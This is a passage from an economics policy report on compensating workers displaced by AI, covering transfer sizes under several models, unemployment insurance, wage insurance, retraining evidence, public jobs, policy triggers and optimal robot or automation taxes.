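| 10% | 0.2% | 5.3% | 37.1% |

At 10% growth, workers need almost no transfers to keep today's pay, but they need transfers of more than a third of GDP to keep their current share of national income. Fast growth makes preventing poverty cheap but doesn't lower the cost of equality, so people who fear the political power of the rich can accept Tabarrok's calculations and still want much larger transfers.

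Some historical evidence suggests that growth can more than make up for a fall in labour's share of income. Autor and Kausik estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the decline in labour's share contributed about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the same automation raised output per hour. They warn that this would not hold if the share fell because companies gained market power, which would lower wages directly. Their method is also fragile because it uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change the result.

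### Losers among workers

Workers as a whole can break even while most of them lose. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and labour's share is 45%. Total pay is then about 0.6 (0.45 × 1.32) of what GDP would have been without AI, which is almost exactly what workers would have earned anyway. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), Tabarrok cites this result as confirming his central point, and his formula does give a transfer of about zero.

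Korinek and colleagues separate the roughly 62% of workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) from other workers. The cognitive workers' combined pay falls by 31%, because wages drop and jobs disappear, leaving nearly 18% of them unemployed. Construction workers, electricians and others outside those occupations gain nearly as much as the cognitive workers lose. Restoring the cognitive workers' income would take about 9% of GDP, roughly what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. Everyone else would still be more than 20% better off than without AI. The economists point out that no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

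In a milder scenario, GDP is 8.3% higher and total pay rises by 1.4%, but the combined pay of cognitive occupations falls by 4.6%. Making up that loss would take about 1.6% of GDP. Compensation takes the largest share of the gains when many firms adopt AI even though it saves them little. In one such case, GDP rises by 7.2%, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic benefits if people believe AI's gains will exceed its losses. But the paper reports the economists' own views, and the last case is unfavorable to AI.

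### Paying the losers in Jackson and Kanik's model

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) explains which workers lose, using a model in which people have to build AI. Customer service agents, routine coders and legal clerks do work that AI can also do, so their pay falls in absolute terms along with the price of AI, even if they all find other work. Nurses, teachers and others whom AI doesn't replace see their pay rise in line with GDP. Machine-learning engineers do best, because AI companies and other employers compete for them.

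A simple case shows how much the losers would need. Suppose there are equal numbers of office workers, whom AI can replace, and engineers, who alone can build it. Both kinds of work are equally important in producing everything else, and everyone starts on pay of 100. If one engineer can build enough AI to do the work of four office workers, competition makes an engineer's pay four times an office worker's. The model then gives:

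| Office workers one engineer can replace | Office worker's pay | Engineer's pay | Rise in GDP | Tax on engineers that keeps office pay at 100 | Tax on engineers that equalises pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 67% | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 113% | 19% | 47% |

The tax needed to protect office workers' old pay rises at first and then falls, because engineers' pay grows faster than the shortfall in office workers' pay. The tax needed to share the gains equally keeps rising as the gap in market pay widens. A government that wanted only to prevent losses could therefore expect its task to get easier after a difficult start.

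Transfers can leave everyone better off whenever total output rises, because the engineers' gain is then larger than the office workers' loss. In the second row, the engineer gives up 50 to restore the office worker's pay and keeps 150. This requires taxes that don't discourage work, which Jackson and Kanik assume. They also assume that displaced workers find jobs, so the model leaves out the cost of unemployment. In the competitive version of the model, all income goes to workers, but in practice much of the gain would go to owners of chips, power plants and land. They suggest taxing those owners in the same way as the engineers.

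In this model, training office workers as engineers wouldn't narrow the pay gap. More engineers would build more AI, which would lower pay for both engineers and the remaining office workers. The people who retrained would still earn more than before.

A company with a monopoly on AI would charge more and sell less, so office workers' pay would fall less, but the country would also gain less. In the case where an engineer can replace four office workers, the office worker would earn about 69 and the engineer 144, and the company would make a profit of 24 for each such pair of workers. GDP would rise by 19% instead of 25%. Restoring the office worker's pay would take 31, which is more than the company's entire profit.

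Profits are too small at first because the company sells little AI, at a small margin, while the price of that AI already sets the pay of every office worker. With these settings, the company's profits cover the shortfall only once an engineer can replace about six workers. Before then, the government would also have to tax the engineers. Jackson and Kanik prove that AI's productivity grows proportionally faster than the company's markup over cost throughout the transition, so a tax on engineers alone would always raise enough.

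Capping the price at the competitive level would leave more to share. The engineer could keep 150 after restoring the office worker's pay, compared with about 113 if the monopoly went untaxed. Many proposals would pay displaced workers out of AI companies' profits. Judging by the model, this could fail in the years when people most need the money. But the model leaves out chipmakers, which have already earned very large profits from AI while few people have lost their jobs to it, so a wider tax base that included them might raise enough earlier.

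### What existing taxes would bring in

Growth would increase tax revenue even if nobody changed the law. Dynan and colleagues estimate how much this would help the American federal budget over 30 years. They start from projections by the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the budget, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%. They then add four scenarios for AI, to which they attach no probabilities:

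| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Change in debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | −39% of GDP |
| 2. Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | −49% of GDP |
| 3. Job losses | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | −49% of GDP |
| 4. Gains to capital | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | −49% of GDP |

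AI helps the budget in every scenario, but debt still ends up well above today's level. In the first scenario, spending that grows more slowly than the economy accounts for 30 of the 39 points of improvement, and higher revenue for only 2. Social Security, the state pension, rises only with prices once a person has retired, and spending on areas such as defence, transport and education falls from 6.1% of GDP to 4.5% in the projections. Dynan and colleagues note that Congress has usually kept such spending roughly stable relative to GDP, so some of the improvement may not happen. A government that wanted pensioners and public services to share in the growth would lose much of the saving from slower spending.

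The second scenario reduces debt more than the first does because richer people pay higher tax rates. Tabarrok's formula gives a transfer of zero in this scenario because labour's share doesn't fall, even though four-fifths of households gain nothing from the economy being 16% larger. Barr's figures imply that those households now receive 48% of income. Giving them 48% of the gains would mean moving 6% to 7% of GDP.

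In the fourth scenario, productivity growth rises by twice as much and GDP is 35% higher after 30 years, but debt falls no further than in the second. The reason is that the United States taxes capital income lightly. Dynan and colleagues put the average federal tax rate on the top fifth's income at 25.9%, and build up a much lower rate for the income that AI would bring to owners:

- New investments that only just cover their cost pay about 10%, because the tax code lets firms deduct much of what they spend on equipment.
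- Existing assets and unusually high profits pay about 28%. That combines the 21% corporate tax with an effective rate of about 9% on capital gains, which owners can postpone and often escape altogether by leaving their assets to heirs.
- An equal mix of the two pays 19%, which Dynan and colleagues cut to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

If the extra income went to both labour and capital, at the 25.9% rate, debt would fall by 94% of GDP and end up lower than it is now.

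By a rough estimate, the extra income in the fourth scenario is about 26% of the larger GDP, so taxing it at 15% would raise just under 4% of GDP. If displaced workers had earned average pay and labour started with 60% of income, replacing all their lost wages would take about 2.7% of GDP. Existing taxes could therefore cover full compensation if Congress used the money for that instead of reducing the debt. But people who kept their jobs would gain nothing from the growth. Restoring labour's 60% share would take about 18% of GDP, far more than current tax rates could raise.

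### Before growth arrives

Tabarrok's example compares incomes after ten years, but workers have to get through the years in between, and output may respond slowly to AI at first. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) explains that firms adopting a major technology must first reorganise their work, train people and buy new software. This takes time and money without producing anything that the statistics count, so measured productivity can slow down before it speeds up.

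If jobs disappeared during that slow period, the early transfers could be larger than the later ones. For example, if growth stayed at 2% for three years while labour's share fell to 50%, workers would need a transfer of 10% of GDP, nearly twice the 5.3% that Tabarrok's technological optimist expects after ten years. The boom that was supposed to fund the transfers would not yet have arrived, so the government would have to borrow the money or tax owners whose incomes had only just begun to rise.

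The size of the transfer also depends on how fast firms can build data centres, power plants and machines. Korinek and colleagues rerun their extreme scenario with different assumptions about how readily investment responds to higher returns. If it responds weakly, owners of existing capital collect more of the gains. Average wages in 2030 are then 9% lower than without AI, and Tabarrok's formula gives a transfer of about 8% of GDP. If firms can add capital without limit, wages are 30% higher than without AI, and workers as a whole need no transfer. Local bans on data centres might therefore reduce workers' pay, although the model doesn't distinguish data centres from other capital.

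Delays hurt older workers most. A 58-year-old who loses an office job may reach retirement before wages recover, and years without work also reduce their Social Security pension. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a shortfall in hiring among 22-to-25-year-olds, which means some young people never get the job that AI would have taken. Compensation based on lost earnings would miss them because they have no previous wage to replace.

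Regional employment totals can also hide lasting harm to workers. Chinese imports cost the United States about 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. Autor and his co-authors found that employment in the places that lost factories generally recovered in full, almost entirely because new people entered the local job market. Very few of the workers who had lost their jobs found work again there. In their third scenario, Dynan and colleagues expect about 3 million people to be out of work because of AI at any one time, though these losses would probably be less concentrated in particular towns, since office jobs exist everywhere.

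## Protecting people who lose their jobs

A government that wants to compensate displaced workers needs programmes that can find them, pay them quickly and help them into other work. Rich countries already run several, though most date from a time when the main threats to jobs were recessions, factory closures and foreign competition. To illustrate what each would do, suppose a 52-year-old American insurance adjuster earns $70,000 a year until her employer gives her work to an AI system.

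### Unemployment insurance

She would first claim unemployment insurance, which American states fund mainly through payroll taxes on employers. Dynan and colleagues describe the usual terms as about half the former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Without the cap, she would get $17,500. But states set their own rules. Florida pays for no more than 12 weeks and replaces less than 15% of average wages, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, a brief from Equitable Growth, a Washington research group. At 15% for 12 weeks, she would get about $2,400.

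Unemployment insurance has two large advantages in dealing with job losses from AI: it already exists, and nobody has to prove why a worker lost her job. But it leaves out most self-employed and gig workers, as well as people without a recent earnings record, such as the 22-year-olds whom firms have stopped hiring. In a 2022 government survey that Equitable Growth cites, almost three-quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified had not applied.

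Unemployment benefits give people time to find a job that suits them, but can also make the search less urgent. Ioana Marinescu and Daphné Skandalis found that jobseekers search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits get close to running out. The loss of urgency matters less when jobs are scarce. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work.

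The adjuster's largest loss would probably be lower pay after she found a new job. The Hamilton Project (2023), a policy group at the Brookings Institution, estimates that people who lose a job they have held for many years typically earn 15% to 25% less each year for the rest of their careers, or about $220,000 in total. Unemployment insurance doesn't cover that loss, because it stops when a person goes back to work.

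### Paying employers to avoid layoffs

Some governments try to prevent layoffs through short-time work, in which a firm cuts its employees' hours instead of dismissing them and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Germany's scheme, Kurzarbeit, covers 60% of lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents, normally for up to a year. If the adjuster's employer halved her hours, it would pay her $35,000 and the state would add about $21,000, ignoring taxes.

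About 1.5 million Germans were on short-time work at the peak in 2009. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, AI Frontiers, 2026) credits the scheme with helping Germany become the only large Western economy to avoid a rise in unemployment during the financial crisis. The economists Michael Burda and Jennifer Hunt found that it also helped that German firms had hired cautiously in the preceding boom, so they had fewer people to dismiss, and that many workers had built up overtime credits to run down.

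Studies of individual firms provide clearer evidence. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais compared Italian firms above and below the size limit for the country's short-time work scheme. The scheme cut hours per employee by about 40% and raised the number of employees by a similar proportion. But unproductive firms were the most likely to join, and when the downturn lasted, the scheme kept workers from moving to more productive firms. In France, Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux found that short-time work saved jobs during the Great Recession only in firms whose revenue had dropped sharply.

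Short-time work subsidies suit firms that expect their customers to come back. An insurer that has automated its claims processing has no reason to return an adjuster to full hours, so the subsidy would only postpone her dismissal. She might still welcome a year on most of her pay while she looked for another job.

Anthropic proposes a version designed for automation, in which firms that adopt AI get tax credits for several years if they move the affected staff into substantially different jobs. The insurer might keep the adjuster to investigate fraud. But the tax authority can't tell which employees a firm would have kept anyway. If a firm with 100 employees planned to dismiss ten, and a credit of $5,000 for each employee persuaded it to keep everyone, the government would spend $500,000 to save ten jobs, or $50,000 per job. Paying only for people who change roles would cost less, but would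 tempt firms to rename jobs to qualify. Anthropic acknowledges that such credits can attract fraud and keep weak firms going.

### Wage insurance

Suppose the adjuster finds a new job that pays $50,000 a year, $20,000 less than her old one. Wage insurance would replace part of the difference. If it paid half for two years, she would receive $10,000 a year on top of her salary, for a total of $60,000. In the third year, her income would fall to $50,000.

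The insurance would also affect which job she took. If she could start at $50,000 now or wait for a job paying $56,000, waiting would gain her $6,000 a year without insurance but only $3,000 with it, because the higher salary would reduce her subsidy by $3,000. She would also have a reason to search harder, since she would get the subsidy only once she was working.

From 2009 the United States ran a scheme like this for workers aged 50 and over within Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. The programme stopped taking new workers in 2022. The scheme also paid half the gap between old and new pay for up to two years, but capped the total at $10,000 and excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000. The adjuster would have used up her entitlement in the first year. If her new salary had been $51,000 instead of $50,000,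 she would have received nothing and been $9,000 worse off that year. Her two years would also have started when her unemployment benefit ran out, even if she was still looking for work.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit to measure the scheme's effects. People who lose their jobs just before and just after turning 50 are much alike, but the older ones had better access to the insurance. They followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Other benefits, such as disability insurance, also become easier to get at 50, so the economists subtracted the gap between the two age groups among workers whose applications to the trade programme were rejected.

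Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years than workers just too young to qualify. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than the younger group's average of $68,630. They earned more mainly because they went back to work sooner, and their new jobs paid no less. The effect on employment had disappeared by the end of the fourth year. Hyman and colleagues calculate that the government more than recovered its costs through higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

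A national scheme would probably do less. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for this one, so they could take vacancies sooner without much effect on other jobseekers. If millions of people had the same subsidy, many would compete for the same jobs, and employers might offer less, knowing that the government would make up half the gap between workers' old and new wages. Earlier schemes were also less successful. A Canadian trial replaced 75% of the gap but had modest effects, partly because participants had to find full-time work within 26 weeks. Few people used a German scheme for older workers, so its effects are uncertain.

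Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists wage insurance among several ways to slow job loss, along with tax incentives for keeping staff, training grants and better matching of workers to employers. He thinks governments should readily accept the costs and inefficiencies of such policies, because productivity gains from AI are likely to offset them. He describes wage insurance as paying people the difference between their old and new salaries. Paying the full difference would protect the adjuster better, but she would get $70,000 in total whether she took a job at $30,000 or $60,000, so she would have little reason to look for the higher-paid one.

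Paying half the gap keeps that incentive but covers little of a permanent loss. If the adjuster earned $20,000 less every year until she was 67, she would lose $300,000, and two years of insurance would replace $20,000 of it.

### Retraining

Training could reduce the loss itself if it led to a better job. Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for courses and for extended unemployment benefits while people took them. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes a 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica as the most widely cited evaluation. That study compared participants with similar unemployed people and estimated the programme's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. After four years, participants had almost caught up with the comparison group but had not made up the pay they lost while training. Many had also finished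 their courses during the Great Recession.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, had a better way to compare similar workers. The Department of Labor assigned each application to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more than others. Workers from the same industry therefore had different chances of getting help for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. Using records on about 300,000 workers, he found that those who got help gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training but had earned about $50,000 more after ten years. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

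The yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year, but only in states where training was short. Hyman suggests that the skills went out of date, a risk that would grow if AI kept changing what employers wanted. Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, found that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on jobs and earnings. For a 52-year-old, that favours wage insurance, because she wouldn't have to give up pay for a year or two first.

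Public training has a weak record on average. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, call the record of American government programmes mixed, with few cases of large, lasting gains. They find much better results from sector-focused programmes, which screen applicants, train them for occupations in which local employers are hiring, and help them find and keep a job.

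The evidence comes from four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants in all. Applicants who won a place earned 14% to 38% more in the year after training than those who did not. In the three evaluations that followed people for between five and eleven years, the gain was still 12% to 34% in the last year measured. Participants earned more mainly because they moved into better-paid occupations. One of the four providers in the WorkAdvance trial, St. Nicks Alliance in New York, had little effect on earnings.

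Most participants in these trials were low-income adults without a degree, whereas the adjuster would need training that took her from $50,000 back to $70,000. Providers also screened applicants, so participants were more motivated and better at reading and mathematics than most people in programmes for low-income workers. Some of the best results came from preparing people for entry-level work in computing and business, where AI now seems to be slowing hiring. The method may still work if providers switch to occupations such as nursing or electrical work, but they would have to notice the change in demand before their trainees graduated.

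### Public jobs and sharing out the work

If there aren't enough private jobs, the government can create some. The Works Progress Administration, the largest American job scheme of the 1930s, employed about 3 million people at its peak, when the labour force was around 50 million. The same share of today's labour force would be about 10 million people. Paying them $40,000 a year each would cost $400 billion, or about 1.2% of GDP, not counting managers and equipment.

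Dynan and colleagues doubt that public works could employ so many people now, because construction needs more skill and machinery than it did then. They suggest jobs caring for children and older people, since much of this work needs little training or equipment. Many families can't afford this care, so public jobs need not displace private ones. South Korea has a broadly similar programme that employed roughly 840,000 people over 60 in 2021, according to Cheng and Schaal. Most of its jobs are part-time and pay little.

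Public jobs can also offer something that cash doesn't. In an experiment among Rohingya refugees, which Dynan and colleagues cite, work improved people's wellbeing more than cash did, and two-thirds of those working were willing to continue for a time without pay. But care work suits some people much better than others. An adjuster who took a care job because she had no alternative might do it badly, and the person in her care would suffer.

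Governments could also divide the existing work among more people by lowering the pension age or encouraging firms to offer shorter weeks. Dynan and colleagues suggest this only for a lasting shortage of jobs. Lowering the pension age would reverse the recent rise in the American age for a full state pension from 65 to 67, and both measures depend on displaced workers being able to do the work that others give up.

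Past attempts to share work among more people have disappointed. Jonathan Gruber and David Wise compared 12 rich countries and found no sign that drawing older people out of work had created jobs for the young. After France cut its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that people who had been working 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs than those already working fewer. Most had kept their monthly pay, which made each hour more expensive for employers. A four-day week on five days' pay would raise the hourly cost of labour by 25%, giving firms another reason to use AI. If pay fell in line with hours, the hourly cost wouldn't rise, but a worker earning $70,000 would then earn $56,000.

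These experiments took place in economies where firms could eventually create new work. Sharing out jobs might do better if AI permanently reduced the amount of paid work, but nobody has tested it under those conditions.

### Why AI job loss is hard to insure

Any programme reserved for people harmed by AI has to decide who qualifies. Third Way, a centrist Washington think tank, proposes wage insurance for older people who have to take lower pay because of AI. The trade programme shows how difficult it is to decide such cases. In its first six years, officials rejected all 26 applications. According to Equitable Growth, they approved 81% in 1980 but fewer than 15% in the next two years, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Decisions also varied so much between investigators that Hyman could use differences in their leniency as a natural experiment.

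Many of the people the trade programme was meant for never got help. Up to 2 million jobs were lost to Chinese imports, but the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Those who qualified often waited months or years.

AI will probably be harder to identify as a cause of job loss than imports, which leave customs records, and employers may blame AI for layoffs they made for other reasons. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* lists six bills introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026. One of them, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. This would improve the statistics, but they would still depend on employers' own explanations.

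Equitable Growth therefore recommends helping all displaced workers generously, whatever the cause, and giving extra support to those whom AI hits hardest. People in certain high-risk occupations could qualify for that support automatically when they lost their jobs. As a compromise, Dynan and colleagues suggest limiting wage insurance to people affected by mass layoffs, in shrinking occupations, or facing large pay cuts. These conditions are easier to verify than AI's role in a dismissal, though they would include some people whom AI hadn't affected.

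Even a universal programme would struggle if AI affected many occupations at once. Insurance works best when only a few of the insured need it at any time. If paralegals, adjusters and customer support staff lost their jobs at the same time, they would apply for the same vacancies. Payroll tax receipts would fall just as claims rose. Many states responded to the last long slump by cutting benefits because their unemployment funds had run low.

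Dynan and colleagues cite a finding that workers displaced by technological change suffer larger long-term falls in earnings than those who lose their jobs for other reasons. Another study found that technological change accounts for nearly half of the average fall in earnings after a job loss, because people without the new skills move to worse-paid occupations. A benefit lasting six months, or even two years, covers a gap between jobs but can do little for someone whose occupation has disappeared.

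### Deciding when to act

An automatic trigger is a rule that changes benefits when an economic measure crosses a threshold, without a new vote in the legislature. This saves time, and legislators can agree on the rule while few workers have been displaced and supporting them doesn't yet look expensive.

The Extended Benefits programme in the United States already adds 13 to 20 weeks of unemployment benefit in states with high unemployment. It has worked so poorly that Congress has passed temporary extensions nine times. The main tests for triggering the extra weeks count only people claiming benefits, or require unemployment to be higher than in the previous two years. The extra weeks can therefore end while unemployment is high but no longer rising, as might happen with lasting displacement.

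Anthropic builds its whole policy framework, published in June 2026, around the unemployment rate. The company sells technology that might displace workers, so it has reasons to favour helping them over limiting AI, though the framework includes some of both.

| Unemployment | What Anthropic proposes for displaced workers |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Wage insurance, retention credits, training linked to employers, better job matching, and easier entry to licensed occupations |
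| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically in every state, help for the worst-hit industries, and monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Income support lasting years, with benefits moving towards the same amount for everyone, and public spending on care and community work |

At about 10%, Anthropic would also support rules on how quickly firms replace workers, provided they apply to every firm. At the highest level it considers new taxes and permanent income support, but isn't yet ready to recommend specific ones. It expects to drop some of the early measures if lasting unemployment takes hold, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduces the framework, Anthropic promises $200 million for research on such policies and $150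 million for early-career fellowships, together about $2 for each American worker.

The highest threshold is vague, and a government would have to know which unemployment peak counted. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, but the monthly figures that began in 1948 have never exceeded 14.8%.

Unemployment is also a late and incomplete measure of harm from AI. The adjuster stops counting as unemployed as soon as she accepts a job at $50,000, although she has lost more than a quarter of her pay. Someone who gives up looking, or goes back to university because nobody is hiring, isn't counted either. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, unemployment reaches only 11.9%, too low to trigger the framework's highest level, even though cognitive workers lose nearly a third of their combined pay.

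The unemployment rate also doesn't show why unemployment has risen. Cheng and Schaal cite research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of recessions. Permanent displacement could therefore look like an ordinary downturn at first. A government that expected a recovery would offer temporary help to people who needed a new occupation.

Anthropic also wants governments to watch labour force participation, wages, underemployment and labour's share of income, but sets no thresholds for them. Governments could set several triggers, each tied to the programme it suits. A fall in an occupation's employment could release training money for its workers, while a rise in long-term unemployment could extend benefits. This would be more complicated, but a single number can't show both a mass layoff and a slow decline in pay.

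Cheng and Schaal organise their roadmap by phase. In the near term, governments would expand wage insurance, short-time work, unemployment benefits and retraining, and build better data and payment systems. In the medium term, as AI completes whole workflows and displacement spreads, they would reform taxes, subsidise jobs in fields such as teaching and elderly care, and support AI that helps workers. In the long term, they would spread ownership and provide essential services to everyone.

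This accommodates both people who expect ordinary disruption and those who expect most work to disappear, since both could be right at different times. But the roadmap gives no dates or thresholds, and its phases may overlap across industries, so a government can't tell from it when to move to the next phase. It also assumes that the economy will reach the last phase. Anthropic's framework does not, and most of its emergency measures could end if unemployment fell again.

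### How much displacement these programmes could handle

Money would probably not be the first constraint on supporting people who lose their jobs. In Dynan and colleagues' third scenario, paying each of the 3 million people out of work half of a $70,000 salary all year would cost $105 billion, or about 0.3% of GDP. Wage insurance would cost less, at $28 billion if 5 million people a year each claimed $5,600, the average amount recipients drew under the trade programme.

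Administration is a more serious obstacle. Trade Adjustment Assistance served at most about 200,000 people a year after the Great Recession. States expanded unemployment insurance to tens of millions of people in the pandemic, but Anthropic notes that many took months to set up emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. States would need to modernise their systems before a crisis.

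The hardest limit is the number of jobs available. American employers had about 7 million vacancies in 2025, roughly one for each unemployed person. If 3 million more people were looking for work, there would be about 1.4 job seekers for each vacancy, which is manageable if their skills are in demand somewhere. In the fourth scenario, about 10 million fewer people would be in work, and there would be about 2.4 job seekers for each vacancy. The ratio exceeded six in 2009, but employers then started hiring again. Wage insurance and training mostly help people reach vacancies, so if the shortage were permanent, these programs would increasingly affect who got a job rather than how many people had one.

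These programmes could probably handle a few million displaced workers if the losses were spread over several years and other industries were growing. Lasting displacement of around 10 million workers would also require public jobs on the scale of the 1930s. If even more people lost their jobs for good, unemployment benefits would have to continue for so long that they became a permanent income.

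Even if these programmes were expanded, they would not cover some losses. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. An adjuster who kept her job but had to accept a pay cut would get no unemployment benefit, because she was still working, and no wage insurance, because she had not been dismissed.

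## Slowing automation or steering it towards helping workers

A government could protect the pay of people who still have jobs by making machines more expensive, so that employers adopt them more slowly. It could also encourage inventors to build tools that make workers more valuable. Bill Gates popularised the first idea in 2017, when he proposed taxing robots that take people's jobs. Most economists who have modelled such a tax recommend a small or temporary one.

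### Why economists usually advise against taxing machines

The usual advice against taxing automation comes from a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. It holds that a government should let firms produce things as cheaply as they can, and then tax what people earn and buy. Suppose a machine can process an insurance claim for $8, while a person costs $10 and could earn as much elsewhere. If a $3 tax on each claim the machine processes leads the insurer to use the person, the country spends $2 more than necessary on every claim. It would do better to use the machine and share out the $2.

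The theorem holds only if the government can tax each kind of worker at a different rate, so that it could, for example, subsidise claims adjusters directly and tax machine-learning engineers more. In practice, income taxes depend on how much people earn, not what work they do. An adjuster whose pay has fallen to $60,000 owes the same as an electrician whose pay has risen to $60,000.

### Helping workers whom income tax cannot target

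*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) models an economy where robots replace routine workers and make everyone else more productive. The government wants to help routine workers but can see only people's incomes. If it gives generous help to everyone on a low income, highly paid people can cut their hours and collect the same help. To earn $400, someone on $20 an hour works 20 hours, while someone on $100 an hour works only four. A robot tax narrows the gap in hourly pay, which makes cutting hours less attractive to highly paid people, so the government can give routine workers more.

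The best tax in their model is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that. It starts high because older workers have already chosen routine careers and can't retrain. It falls to zero because lasting support for routine jobs would draw young people, who can still choose, into occupations that machines are taking over. The government would be tempted to extend the tax every decade, so the plan works only if people believe it will end. It also assumes that young people know which careers are safe. If AI keeps reaching jobs that looked safe when people trained for them, every generation will include workers who are stuck, which would be a reason to keep the tax for longer.

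Gates wanted the tax to replace revenue from lost jobs, but that reason doesn't apply in this model, because automation raises total tax revenue.

Robots have mostly replaced people in the middle of the pay scale, which complicates the argument. In *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, Thuemmel (2018) points out that a robot tax narrows the gap between routine workers and professionals but widens the gap between routine workers and low-paid manual workers such as cleaners. He estimated the optimal US robot tax at 1.8% if people can't change occupation and 0.86% if they can, with gains of about $21 and $9 per person a year. In the published version, Thuemmel (2023) found that the government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them only once they become cheap. Taxing robots differently from other equipment added almost nothing to what changes in income tax could achieve.

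*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) shows that the best tax on robots depends mainly on how much they change wages at each level of the pay scale, which economists can measure without assuming how robots and people work together. One study the paper uses found that each extra robot per 1,000 American workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. The paper's published estimate is a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), a story from MIT's news office. The estimate in an earlier draft was 3.78% to 6.42%, so the best rate remains uncertain even with this method.

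They also conclude that the tax may need to fall as robots spread, even if inequality is rising. A tax can only discourage additional robots, and each additional robot has little effect on wages in an economy that already has many.

These estimates are all for industrial robots, whereas AI threatens the jobs of many office workers who earn more than average. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. Before then, AI may narrow the pay gap between cognitive and manual workers, so a government that cares about inequality has less reason to discourage it.

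### When displaced workers cannot borrow

A government might want to slow automation even if it didn't care about inequality. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, start from the fact that displaced workers' earnings usually rise again once they find new work, but the workers can't borrow against that future income. Suppose automation costs an adjuster $20,000 this year and brings her $40,000 in ten years. She might accept that exchange if she could get a cheap loan, but without one she may lose her home before the gain arrives. Her employer weighs present and future profits at the market interest rate and ignores her shortage of cash, so it automates too soon.

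In one model of the American economy, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It lengthens the time automation takes to get halfway from 16 years to 22. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Giving displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 each, twice the cap in the old American wage insurance scheme.

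Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reach higher tax rates because they find that workers leave routine jobs very slowly. Only 2.7% of Americans in these jobs left each year, so about three-quarters would still have been there after ten years. Their incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a tax of 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995, phased out afterwards, would have prevented these losses over the whole period. They accept that paying the affected workers directly would have been better, but it is hard to distinguish those workers from people who lost income for other reasons.

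They also distinguish taxing a technology from slowing its development. Suppose a machine does an hour's work for $30, so nobody doing the same work can earn more than $30. A 10% tax raises that limit to $33, and the government collects $3 per machine hour, which it can pay to households. If engineers had failed to get the cost below $33, workers would earn the same $33, but there would be no $3 to pay out. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that slowing technical progress brings no gain, even without a tax. Their reasoning is an argument against slowing AI research to protect jobs, but not against slowing it for other reasons, such as safety.

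Firms may also ignore the sales that their layoffs cost other firms. In the earlier seven-firm example, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formula gives a tax of $30 per automated task, which is the loss that automating the task imposes on the firm's rivals.

| Study | Why a tax helps | Best tax | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Income tax can't target routine workers | 7% | Zero after 30 years |
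| Thuemmel (2018) | Same | 0.86% to 1.8% | Close to zero as robots get cheaper |
| Costinot and Werning | Same | 1% to 3.7% | May fall as robots spread |
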